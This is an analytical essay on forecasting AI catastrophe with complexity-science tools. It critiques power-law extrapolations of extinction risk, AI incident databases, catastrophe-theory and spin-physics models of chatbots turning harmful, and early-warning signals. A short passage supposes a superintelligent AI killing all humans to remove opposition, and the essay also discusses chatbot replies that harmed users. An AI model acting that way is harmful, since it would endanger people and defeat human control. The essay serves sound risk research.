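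The sizes of natural hazards don't all follow the same type of distribution. Álvaro Corral and Álvaro González found that impact fireballs and Californian earthquakes follow a power law up to the largest events in the data. For tropical cyclones and rainfall, the power law stops holding at large sizes, and truncated lognormals describe sinkholes and wildfires better. Some of these limits are obvious, since a wildfire can't burn more land than is available.

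Asteroids are the main exception to the problem of extrapolation. There is evidence about how often very large ones hit the Earth, so forecasters can estimate the frequency of an apocalyptic impact without extending a curve beyond the data. For AI, they have to use the tail of some other hazard's size distribution, and their estimate depends largely on which hazard they choose.

### An argument that 6 percent is too high

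In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens offered some off-the-cuff probabilities: a 30 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and perhaps a 20 percent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. A commenter multiplied them to get a 6 percent chance of extinction within ten years, then tested that figure against the tail for wars:

1. Fits to war deaths have an average tail index of 1.60, so a toll ten times as large is 10^(−1.60), or 0.025, times as likely.
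2. Killing everyone is a toll ten times as large as killing a tenth of humanity.
3. The probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity would therefore be 0.06/0.025, or 2.39.

No probability can exceed 1, so the commenter concluded that 6 percent was far too high.

The argument treats 1.60 as a tail index, but it is a density exponent, which is one higher than the tail index. It is the average from a review of seven published analyses, whose values range from 1.35 to 1.74, and Clauset's 1.53 is the same kind of exponent. The average tail index is therefore 0.60. Braumoeller's estimates provide a check. He put the chance that a war becomes twice as bad as the Second World War at 1 in 200, and the chance that it kills eight billion people at 3 in 10,000. Measured by battle deaths, the second war would be about 240 times as deadly as the first but only 17 times less likely, which implies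 a tail index of about 0.5. With an index of 1.60, it would be about 6,500 times less likely.

With an index of 0.60, a toll ten times larger is 0.25 times as likely, and step 3 gives a probability of 24 percent, which is high but not impossible.

A power law for the sizes of separate events gives the expected number of events, which can be greater than 1, so even the original 2.39 is not a contradiction. If disasters on that scale happened independently at an average rate of 2.39 per decade, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 91 percent. The table extends the calculation to smaller disasters, starting each time from 0.06 expected extinctions.

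| AI disasters in ten years that kill at least | Expected number, tail index 1.60 | Expected number, tail index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10% of humanity | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1%, or 8 million people | 3,800 | 3.8 |

The corrected argument still has some force. Someone who accepts the 6 percent and a tail like that of wars should expect nearly four AI disasters with at least 8 million deaths each in the next decade. Most people would find that hard to believe, so they would have to give up one of the two assumptions.

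Dickens dropped the power-law tail in his reply, saying that a superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one. He put the chance that AI kills only around a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 1,000. He also suggested that power laws suit mixtures of many different kinds of event, such as mass deaths from all causes. On this view, nearly all of the 6 percent is the chance of extinction itself, and a decade without smaller AI disasters would not be reassuring.

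His reply correctly points out that the argument gives no reason to think AI deaths and war deaths share a cause. But the claim that AI would kill "everyone or no one" needs an argument too. A superintelligent AI trying to remove all human opposition might have reason to leave no survivors, while an AI that people stopped halfway, or that one country used against another, could kill hundreds of millions without killing everyone.

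The commenter could also repair the argument by claiming that the tail gets steeper near the top, since deaths can't exceed the population. For 6 percent to be impossible in the sense originally intended, the average tail index between death tolls of a tenth of humanity and all of it would have to exceed 1.22. It might, but there are no data from that range for wars or AI.

Forecasts by other people show a much smaller gap between catastrophe and extinction than the fortyfold one that an index of 1.60 implies. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that asked how likely catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity) and extinction were by 2100. The median expert gave 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The ratios of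 catastrophe to extinction are about 3 and 9, while an index of 0.60 implies a ratio of 4. These are opinions about all causes combined, so they can't confirm any index for AI.

The commenter had also extrapolated a power law from community forecasts of small AI catastrophes and got a 0.004 percent chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100. Dickens answered that even someone 99 percent confident in that model should get most of their estimate from the alternatives. If they gave the remaining 1 percent of their confidence to a model that puts the chance of extinction at 6 percent, that model would add 0.06 percentage points to their estimate, 15 times the power law's figure.

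### What AI incident data can add

Data on AI accidents would be a more natural starting point than data on wars if they measured harm. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection, *RiskNet*, by grouping 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They report a power-law exponent of 2.53 for the number of news reports per incident. An embarrassing chatbot error at a famous company can attract more coverage than a fatal one at an obscure hospital, so this exponent doesn't show how deaths are distributed.

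It may not describe news coverage very well either. Zhang and colleagues add a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. When they tried a looser rule that accepted a chain of matches, one incident grew to more than 260,000 reports. Under the stricter rule, the largest incident has 151 reports. For each report, the program runs two searches and looks for matches among the 150 most similar texts in each. The largest incident is exactly one report over that limit, which suggests that the limit may have cut off the top of the distribution.

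RiskNet also assigns each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. These levels are ordered categories, so "high" is not a fixed multiple of "limited", and nobody can calculate a tail index from them. The model that assigned the labels matched the experts' labels only 54 percent of the time.

Counting deaths would help, but the counts would still depend on what gets reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that incident databases can't measure risk without knowing how widely people use a system and what share of incidents is reported. Databases that rely on the media also miss minor events and overrepresent prominent ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose the true tail index is 1.6 and the chance that an incident gets reported is proportional to the square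 root of its death toll. Over the range where this holds, the recorded incidents have a tail index of 1.1. Extending the recorded curve to a death toll 1,000 times as large then overstates the probability by a factor of about 30.

Data on self-driving cars are better. Companies that test them in California must report every collision and the distance driven, so Abraham and colleagues can compare media reports with actual collision rates per mile. Such records can show whether a known kind of accident is becoming more common, but even a perfect record of car crashes would contain nothing close to a global catastrophe.

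In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff extended several curves from "critical" AI incidents to eight billion deaths and got at most a 0.104 percent chance of that many deaths over 50 years, but warned that the fit was "tenuous and poor". Freitas-Groff also got an average of 6.7 percent from the record of what happens to existing species when a much more capable one emerges, and 0.005 percent from known extinction threats such as asteroids. These averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, so the choice of comparison matters far more than the details of any curve through the AI incidents.

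## Testing tipping-point formulas borrowed from physics

Some arguments about AI use an equation from physics as well as a pattern. An equation is easier to test than a resemblance because anyone can work out its implications and compare them with those of a simpler rule.

### Catastrophe theory

In the late 1960s the French mathematician René Thom began to classify the ways a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. For example, a ball might always roll to the bottom of the nearest dip in a landscape while someone slowly reshapes the landscape by turning a few dials. The ball usually moves only slightly, but if its dip flattens out, it rolls away. Thom's classification implies that with up to four dials, such changes typically take one of only seven forms, called the elementary catastrophes.

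The simplest is the fold, which has one dial, a, and a landscape of height

V = x³ − ax

The ball can rest only where the slope, 3x² − a, is zero. If a is positive, there is a dip at x = √(a/3) and a hump at x = −√(a/3). As a falls to zero, the dip and the hump move towards each other and merge. When a is negative, the ball has nowhere to rest.

The classification describes the landscape only near the point where the dip vanishes, and it allows any smooth stretching of the axes. It therefore doesn't determine how far the ball rolls or whether a real system has such a landscape.

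Christopher Zeeman and others applied catastrophe theory widely in biology and the social sciences. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) used a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as their main example and objected that the catastrophes in such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". Someone who already knows that wars can start suddenly learns little from a drawing of a fold unless it also predicts when the jump will happen or how large it will be. The theory works much better for a buckling beam, because engineers can calculate the energy landscape from the forces.

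### Does crossing a threshold produce a heavy tail?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses the fold to connect sudden changes in AI systems with heavy-tailed losses. The state x might measure how misaligned a system is, and the dial might be its computing power or the strength of an attack on it. The dial varies at random, and losses begin when it crosses a threshold. Perrier concludes that the losses then have a tail like a power law.

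The fold doesn't support this. Its threshold is at a = 0, and just above that the stable state x = √(a/3) is close to zero, so barely crossing the threshold does little damage. If a follows a standard normal distribution and the loss equals x, the loss distribution has an extremely thin tail. A loss above 1 requires a to exceed 3, which has a probability of about 0.001, and a loss above 2 requires a to exceed 12, which has a probability of about 10^−33.

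The fold also has no resting point below the threshold, where Perrier assumes a safe state. Reversing the sign of a restores the safe state, but then there is no resting point beyond the threshold, so the equation doesn't determine the size of the jump. The next catastrophe in Thom's list, the cusp, allows a jump between two stable states. In the table's example, V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax, the state jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 as a rises past 0.38.

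| State beyond the threshold | Distribution of a | Chance it exceeds 1 | Exceeds 2 | Exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, √(a/3) | Normal | 0.001 | 10^−33 | practically 0 |
| Cusp, with a real jump | Normal | 0.35 | 10^−9 | practically 0 |
| Fold, √(a/3) | Power law, tail index 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Infinite at the threshold, 1/√a | Normal | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Only the last two rows have a power-law tail. In the third row, the tail comes from the distribution of a. In the fourth, it comes from assuming that the state becomes infinite at the threshold. Perrier makes that assumption in the proof, but the state stays finite at the threshold in both the fold and the cusp.

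The proof also combines two incompatible cases. If the state is infinite at the threshold, the worst losses occur when *a* is just above it. The theorem instead equates a loss above *y* with *a* exceeding the threshold by a margin that shrinks to zero as *y* grows. Taken literally, this makes arbitrarily large losses about as likely as crossing the threshold at all. Later in the same proof, the margin grows with *y*, as it should for the fold.

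Perrier acknowledges that different distributions of the parameter *a* can produce different tails. This is the more important point, because a forecaster therefore has to measure how *a* varies, and the paper doesn't identify such a parameter in any real AI system. The advice to keep critical parameters well away from their thresholds is sensible, but it would be equally sensible if the losses had a thin tail.

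### A formula for when a chatbot turns bad

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo derived a formula for how much good output a language model produces before the output turns bad. They started from a single attention head, the component that weights earlier tokens, and modeled it much as physicists model interacting magnetic spins.

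Let A stand for the prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. Each is a vector, and the dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each symbol in the text so far a weight proportional to e raised to its dot product with the latest symbol.
2. Average the vectors using those weights.
3. Choose as the next symbol the one with the largest dot product with that average.

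After the prompt and n good symbols, the average is proportional to e^(A·B) · A + n · e^(B·B) · B. The output turns bad when this has a larger dot product with D than with B. Solving for n gives

n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] · e^(B·(A − B))

rounded up to a whole number. If A is already closer to D than to B, in the sense of having a larger dot product with it, the output is bad from the start. If it begins well and B·B is larger than B·D, it stays good.

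A later paper, Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), gives an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The numerator is 0.143, the denominator is 0.038 and the exponential is 0.70, so n* is about 2.6 and the output turns bad after three good symbols. Entering the prompt twice doubles the numerator, which raises n* to 5.3, or six good symbols. This prediction is specific enough that tests on real models could easily show it to be wrong.

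The algebra is correct, but it has little to do with harm. A delayed turn requires B·D to be larger than B·B, which is possible only if D is longer than B. If all the vectors had the same length, good output would never turn bad later. Nothing in the formula makes D harmful, either. Swapping the labels gives a model that starts badly and then improves, and Johnson and Huo show examples of that too.

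The derivation also leaves out most of a language model. It models one attention head instead of hundreds, ignores word order and replaces the learned matrices with ones that change nothing. It reduces each kind of content to a single vector and always picks the top-scoring symbol. In the first paper, the formula agreed exactly with a simulation of this simplified head, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real models. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) acknowledge the one-head model's "massive over-simplifications" and derive a version for many layers.

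### What simpler rules would have scored

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small language models, with between 124 and 410 million parameters each, in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026). The prompts were "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", with a question about the capital of France as a control. For each topic, they averaged the model's internal vectors over six good phrases to get B and over six bad ones to get D.

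The test was whether the formula could predict if the output would turn bad immediately or later, and it was right in 16 of 18 cases. In May, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21 in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They compared this with guessing at 50 percent accuracy, which would do as well only about once in 10,000 attempts.

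A coin toss is too weak a baseline, because most of the outputs turned bad immediately. The February paper itself reports that always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13 of 18 cases. Guessing with that success rate would get 16 or more of the 18 right about 9 percent of the time. The larger model adds only three cases, so always predicting "immediately" would score between 13 and 16 out of 21. The cases also aren't independent, since the same three prompts recur across related models.

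| What the test asked | Johnson and Huo's method | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate or delayed, six models | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 by always answering "immediate" |
| Immediate or delayed, seven models | 19 of 21 | 13 to 16 of 21 by the same rule |
| Does any bad sentence appear, six models | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 by always answering "yes" |

A more serious problem is that the definitions guarantee that any prediction of an immediate turn is correct. The method lets the model generate one token and then predicts an immediate turn if the text so far has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. Johnson and Huo count an immediate turn as observed if the same inequality holds after the first token. If they scored the cases by these definitions, 13 of the 16 successes were guaranteed, and the formula was right in three of the other five cases.

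Even those cases don't test the whole formula. The exponential is always positive, so it can change the length of a delay but not whether there is one. The immediate-or-delayed scores therefore depend only on the signs of two dot products. In July, Huo and Johnson reported the same score of 19 out of 21 as support for their theory of many layers, but that test uses the same one-token rule.

As a separate check, the AI model Claude and human readers classified each generated sentence as good or bad by its meaning, and they agreed on every sentence. "Bad" included off-topic and degenerate sentences, which small models often produce. This classification matched the vector-based one for 16 of 18 outputs on whether the output contained anything bad. The other two outputs were the only ones with no bad sentences, but the vector-based classification had labelled both bad. They contained negations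 such as "The Earth is not flat", whose vectors resemble those of the claims they deny. Assuming that every output contained something bad would also have matched the classification by Claude and the human readers for 16 of 18 outputs.

### Evidence from real conversations

The May paper also examines 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content classified as bad was the strongest predictor of another bad reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7. A bad user message just before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made practically no difference. Johnson and Huo argue that this ordering fits their theory and no competing account.

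A much simpler account produces the same ordering. Suppose half of all conversations concern subjects on which 10 percent of replies are bad, the other half concern subjects on which 50 percent are, and no reply affects any other. The share of bad replies so far would still help predict the next one, because it helps show which kind of conversation this is. One recent message would be less predictive, and length would not be predictive. The two odds ratios also aren't directly comparable, since one is for a share and the other for a yes-or-no event.

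The data contain some evidence against the purest form of this account. Bad replies cluster within a conversation more than they would in random order. The correlation between one reply and the next is 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. Something therefore changes during the conversation, but it could be the subject. The correlation is also weak for a theory in which bad output locks itself in.

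Johnson and Huo describe this as a prediction made 11 months before the conversations became public, citing their April 2025 paper. That paper's main text derives the formula for a single response but doesn't state the predictions about conversations they later tested. The formula does imply that bad content already in the text brings the turning point closer, but many people would have expected that without any physics.

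### From insurgencies to tokens

"Fusion-fission" refers to groups that repeatedly merge and break up, as herds of animals do. Johnson used the idea to explain human conflict long before he applied it to AI. In 2009 he and others reported in *Nature* that the sizes of attacks in nine insurgencies followed power laws with density exponents near 2.5. In their model, insurgent groups merge, occasionally shatter into individuals, and attack in proportion to their strength, which produces an exponent of 2.5.

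The data recorded casualties, not groups merging or shattering, so they can't show that this process was the cause. In 2010 Aaron Clauset and Frederik Wiegel showed that the exponent doesn't depend on certain details of the model. This makes the prediction more robust, but it also means the exponent can't be used to test those details. Evidence of how insurgents organize would be a stronger test.

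In the AI papers, the vectors for individual tokens merge and separate. Johnson and Huo put 65 tokens through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B and linked any two whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The largest cluster held 12 tokens at the start and 63 after one layer. It shrank to about half the tokens by layer 8, grew to include all 65 by layer 17, stayed that size through layer 28, and shrank to 15 by the end.

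This is a measurement inside a real model, which the insurgency work lacked, but it doesn't show that tokens and insurgents share a mechanism. The model's layers apply fixed, learned calculations, whereas insurgents decide whom to join. Johnson and Huo had derived the formula for n* from a single attention head a year earlier, and it contains no term for groups merging or splitting, so its hit rate would be the same even if the fusion-fission account were wrong.

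They also report that the model's leaning towards the bad answer grew to 405 times its early value for a prompt about a flat Earth, but only 25 times for the question about France. The leaning is C·(D − B), where C is the average vector of the conversation so far. If every vector became 20 times as long without changing direction, the leaning would grow 400-fold. It also starts close to zero, so any ratio to its early value is unstable. Vector length alone can't explain why the growth differs between the two questions, but three contested prompts and one control are too few to establish what does.

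Outside researchers have tested the underlying comparison with magnetic spins. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) calculated how strongly each of GPT-2's 144 heads should favor the right answer to 20 factual prompts. The head whose predictions correlated most strongly with the model's actual preferences had a correlation of −0.70, so it tended to push against the model's answer.

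Bhattacharjee and Lee call this the first strong evidence for the comparison in a production-grade model. But if the 144 heads were independent and unrelated to the answers, at least one would still correlate this strongly about 10 percent of the time. Switching off that head on one test prompt barely changed the model's preference, from −0.85 to −0.88, while switching off a control head moved it to −1.72. The experiment supports the ordinary view that many heads contribute to an answer, and it didn't test when good output turns bad.

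### Early-warning signals

The fold does make one prediction that doesn't require knowing what happens after the jump. A ball in a steep dip returns quickly after a small push. As the dip flattens, it returns more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. Near the bottom of the dip, the rate of return is

λ = 6√(a/3)

If small random pushes keep disturbing the ball, the variance of its position is proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between its positions at two times separated by T is e^(−λT). When a falls from 3 to 0.03, λ falls from 6 to 0.6. The variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between positions half a time unit apart rises from 0.05 to 0.74. Ecologists and climate scientists therefore look for rising variance and correlation as signs that a lake or an ice sheet is approaching a tipping point.

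Researchers have often tested these signals on historical records of systems that did tip. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated a population that grows if it is large but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point and any collapse happened by chance. Many of the 266 runs that collapsed showed rising variance and correlation beforehand.

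The signals appeared because a population can cross the threshold by chance only through an unusual run of losses. Those losses push successive values in the same direction and away from the average, which raises both measures even though the population's tendency to recover hasn't changed. A researcher who studied only the collapses would conclude that the warning worked. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up by the same authors, adds that any unusually large departure from the average can show rising variance, even if it doesn't end in a collapse.

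Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a fold, which produced no false alarms in the 266 runs. They caution that such models can also have the same bias. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), finds that even a real tipping point can be hard to detect reliably in advance from summary statistics such as variance. It recommends plotting the share of real transitions a signal detects against its false-alarm rate.

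The fallacy in the title is confusing the chance of a signal before a collapse with the chance of a collapse after a signal. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 conversations with a chatbot turn harmful, and an alarm sounds in 18 of those and in 98 of the other 980. The alarm sounds in 90 percent of the harmful conversations, but only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16 percent, are correct. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of beehives, uses the same reasoning. It examines whether colonies can tip, whether tipping would produce the signal, whether realistic measurements would detect the signal, and whether the signal distinguishes colonies that collapse from those that survive.

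AI researchers are better placed than ecologists to answer the last question, because they can repeat a training run or a conversation many times and keep the cases in which nothing happened. Repeated runs would be a good way to test whether fluctuations grow before abrupt learning during training.

Johnson and Huo propose their formula as a real-time warning, but their data contain few cases in which nothing bad happened. In the sentence test, the vectors gave a warning for all 18 outputs, including the two that contained nothing bad. All 19 people whose conversations they analysed had reported harm. Estimating how often the warning would be false requires a large sample of ordinary conversations, most of which stay harmless.

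## How much a shared regularity should change a forecast

If an AI system shows the same curve as sandpiles or cities, that is some evidence of a shared cause. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the curve appears without that cause. Philosophers of physics have analysed in detail a similar inference, which uses a laboratory fluid to learn about black holes.

### A black hole in the laboratory

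In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off heat radiation. Nobody can check this directly, because the radiation would be far too weak to detect against the background radiation that fills space. The calculation also has a weak point, because it traces the radiation back to waves too short for current physics to describe reliably. These waves stretch enormously as they escape from near the edge of the black hole.

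In 1981 William Unruh proposed imitating this with a fluid. If a fluid drains away faster than sound travels through it, sound can't escape upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for the sound have the same form as Hawking's and predict a faint thermal emission of sound. The calculation has the same weak point, because it relies on sound waves shorter than the distance between atoms. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting the effect in an extremely cold gas.

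Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, asked whether a successful experiment on a fluid should make anyone more confident about real black holes. In their model, if the assumptions behind the fluid model and Hawking's model are independent, the experiment doesn't change the probability that Hawking's model is right, even though the equations match.

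The experiment matters only if some uncertain assumption supports both models. Here that assumption, X, is that very short waves make no significant difference to the radiation, whatever the system is made of. Let x be the probability of X. Let m₁ be the probability that Hawking's model is right if X is true, and m₀ the probability if X is false. Let a₁ and a₀ be the corresponding probabilities that the experiment detects the effect. Detecting it then raises the probability of Hawking's model by

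x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(a₁ − a₀) / (x·a₁ + (1 − x)·a₀)

This is zero if X is already certain, if X makes no difference to black holes, or if it makes no difference to the fluid. The table shows the probability of Hawking's model when m₁ is 0.9, m₀ is 0.1, and each new kind of experiment is 1.9 times as likely to succeed if X is true.

| Successful experiments | If x starts at 0.5 | If x starts at 0.05 |
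|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The probability cannot exceed 0.9, because laboratory work can at most make X certain. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation and infer that even a very wide range of experiments would not be conclusive.

They think a rational person should start with x above one half, because Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that short waves hardly matter under certain conditions. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, object that nobody knows whether black holes meet those conditions. Unruh and Schützhold had themselves found exceptions that did not look physically unreasonable. A lower starting value therefore seems easier to defend, and one experiment then changes little.

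### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reject the whole approach in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*. In the last column of the table, ten experiments raise the probability from 0.14 to 0.88 without anyone observing a black hole. Crowther et al. regard this sort of result as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

In their view, the experiments can support only the conditional claim that anything current black hole theory describes accurately will radiate. Whether the theory describes real black holes accurately is a separate question, and the one that needs an answer. Choosing a cautious value for x doesn't help, because the dispute is about whether to link X to black holes at all. Anyone who draws that link has already assumed some probability that black holes belong to the same class as the fluids.

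Crowther and colleagues compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that any system with a certain functional design is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. Observing thousands of conscious humans would raise both probabilities. The dualist can still object that these observations provide no evidence about disputed cases, such as whether the population of China as a whole is conscious.

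Nappo and Cangiotti reply in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* (2025) that this objection would rule out too much good science. In 1610 Galileo argued that the Moon has mountains, because the wavy line between its bright and dark parts resembles the shadows that mountains cast at sunrise on Earth. That resemblance was evidence even though he had to assume that light behaves on the Moon as it does on Earth, which nobody had confirmed.

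One middle position relies on the philosopher Mary Hesse's conditions for a good analogy. People must be able to recognize the similarities independently of the argument. The similarities must be relevant to the predicted feature, through a cause or an explanation. No known difference must directly undermine the prediction. On this view, an analogy that meets these conditions provides some support, though less than Dardashti and colleagues suggest.

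This seems the best of the three positions. Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiment doesn't supply the link, but someone can have independent reasons to accept it, as Galileo did. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) defends the laboratory work more modestly, in a way even the sceptics could mostly accept. It argues that the experiments test how robust certain predictions are and were never meant to reveal the full theory of gravity.

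Field (2021) argues in *Putting theory in its place* that a universality argument can be significantly relevant to a system only if researchers know enough about the system's microscopic structure or can test its large-scale behaviour. Both are difficult for black holes, but researchers can test today's AI models directly, so arguments about AI are in one way easier to settle.

However, we can't experiment on future AI systems, just as we can't experiment on black holes. An experiment on a current model is therefore an analogue experiment, and applying its result to future systems requires an argument that the differences between them don't matter. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) distinguishes internal validity, which means learning something true about the system in the laboratory, from external validity, which means that the result applies to the systems of interest.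 A flawless test of one model has internal validity, but its result may not apply to future systems.

*On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) distinguishes robust results from universal ones. A result is robust if it survives changes in the microscopic details of one type of system, and universal if it holds across different types. For magnets and fluids, the renormalization group explains both robustness and universality. Arguments about Hawking radiation that do well at establishing one tend to do badly at establishing the other. Similarly, a result that holds for every random seed of one AI model is robust, but it may not hold for a model with a different design.

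### From a curve to a probability

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a probability of 0.2 that an AI system shares a particular mechanism with the system it is being compared to. Suppose also that a straight line on log-log axes appears in 90 percent of systems that share the mechanism and in 60 percent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 AI systems, 200 would share the mechanism and 180 of those would show the line, but so would 480 of the other 800. Seeing the line therefore raises the probability from 0.2 to 180/660, or about 0.27.

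A data collapse, in which rescaled measurements from different systems fall on one curve, is harder to produce by accident. If 80 percent of systems with the mechanism pass this test and only 5 percent of those without it do, a pass raises the probability that a system has the mechanism from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Evidence | Seen if the mechanism is shared | Seen if it isn't | Probability, starting from 0.2 | Probability, starting from 0.02 |
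|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| No straight line | 10% | 40% | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Collapse | 80% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| No collapse | 20% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Collapse, if other mechanisms often produce one | 80% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, a straight line is weak evidence for the mechanism, but the lack of one counts against it nearly as much as a failed collapse does. Plotting the data is therefore an easy way to rule a mechanism out.

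The result for the collapse depends mostly on the assumption that only 5 percent of unrelated systems pass. Researchers can get this figure badly wrong. In work on brain avalanches, for example, models without a critical point passed tests meant to detect one. If the true figure were 30 percent, the mechanism would still be less likely than not after a pass.

Collecting more weak evidence helps much only if the cases are independent. Ten independent AI systems with straight lines would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.94. But ten chatbots trained on similar text, or ten websites with the same kind of feed, may all show the line for one reason unrelated to the hypothesis, and so count for little more than a single system.

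The mechanism is only part of the forecast. If s is the probability that the AI system shares it, the probability of harm is

s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₀

where h₁ is the chance of harm with the mechanism and h₀ the chance without it. Say these are 30 and 10 percent. The forecast starts at 14 percent. A straight line raises it to 15.5 percent, a collapse raises it to 26 percent, and a failed collapse lowers it to 11 percent. (This assumes that the evidence affects the forecast only through the mechanism.)

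Even if we were certain the mechanism was present, the forecast would rise only to 30 percent, and we would have to estimate that figure from evidence other than the curve. If the harm is equally likely with or without the mechanism, the analogy shouldn't change the forecast at all.

### What each kind of conclusion requires

Altmann's rule that stronger claims for a law require stronger evidence also applies to forecasts. Someone who imports an argument from complexity science has to establish that the pattern is real, that it is general, that the cases share a cause and that the consequence follows. How firmly they have to establish each claim depends on the conclusion.

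| Conclusion | What someone has to show | How far it may go beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to look for something | The pattern is real in at least one other system, and a shared cause that could lead to harm is a serious possibility. The pattern need not be general | No distance, because the warning ends in a measurement of the AI system |
| A direction of effect | The pattern is real, the AI system shares the cause, and the consequence has the predicted sign. The pattern must be general enough to cover systems like this one | To similar systems, as long as the same cause operates and nothing stronger opposes it |
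| A number, such as a probability, size or date | All four claims, with the quantity measured in the AI system or derived from a theory of which details matter | As far as the same method has already forecast successfully under similar conditions |

An example from pharmacology shows how a shared regularity can be a reason to investigate. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* recounts that in 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann saw meperidine make the tails of mice curl into an S shape. Morphine has the same effect, so it was worth testing whether meperidine also relieves pain. It does, but the mice couldn't have shown what dose a person needs.

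The same analogy can support one kind of conclusion but not another. The analogy with epidemics is a good reason to check whether faults spread between AI agents. The claim that isolating the busiest agents would slow a fault's spread is about the direction of an effect, so it requires evidence that the fault spreads through contact. The claim that a fault will persist however rarely agents pass it on requires much stronger evidence about the network of contacts, because it gives a specific value, zero, for the epidemic threshold (the transmission rate below which a fault dies out).

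Under controlled conditions, numerical forecasts can still be accurate far beyond the data they are fitted to, as OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss was. That success supports using the same method to forecast loss again, but not to forecast how many people a model will harm.

### Acting early without a forecast

Some writers use complexity to argue for action when no good forecast is available. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, attribute five properties of complex systems to AI: nonlinear growth, unpredictable new abilities, feedback loops, cascading failures and extreme risks. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, revise rules as they learn more, and sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from testers who try to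 make a model misbehave.

Critics of such precaution say it gives up the benefits of new technology without weighing them against the risk. Kolt and colleagues answer that the losses from delay often multiply when harm spreads, while those from early action often just add up.

Suppose a fault in an AI product has caused 1 million dollars of damage, and restrictions to stop it cost 1 million dollars a week. Regulators could save 10 million dollars by waiting ten weeks to find out whether the fault is spreading. If it is spreading and the damage doubles every week, the total will reach 1,024 million dollars by then, so even a 1 percent chance of such growth justifies acting at once. If the damage would instead grow by 1 million dollars a week, acting at once would break even only if the fault were certain to be spreading.

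The argument therefore requires that harm multiplies, which regulators have to check in each case, but it doesn't require a power law. Growth can also stop by itself. A fault that spreads to twice as many systems every week slows down once it has affected most of the systems it can reach.

A second objection is that the losses from caution can also compound, as when a rule delays a technology whose benefits would have grown every year. The argument is therefore stronger for extra safeguards, the example Kolt and colleagues give, than for a long ban.

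Some analogies used in arguments about AI risk are weaker than the advice they support. One compares new abilities in AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature, but experiments on language models haven't established a critical size at which abilities appear. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics test on which earlier models had managed 2 percent, although the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. This shows that experts can be badly surprised, whether or not the change resembles freezing, which is reason enough to keep testing models and to make rules easy to revise.

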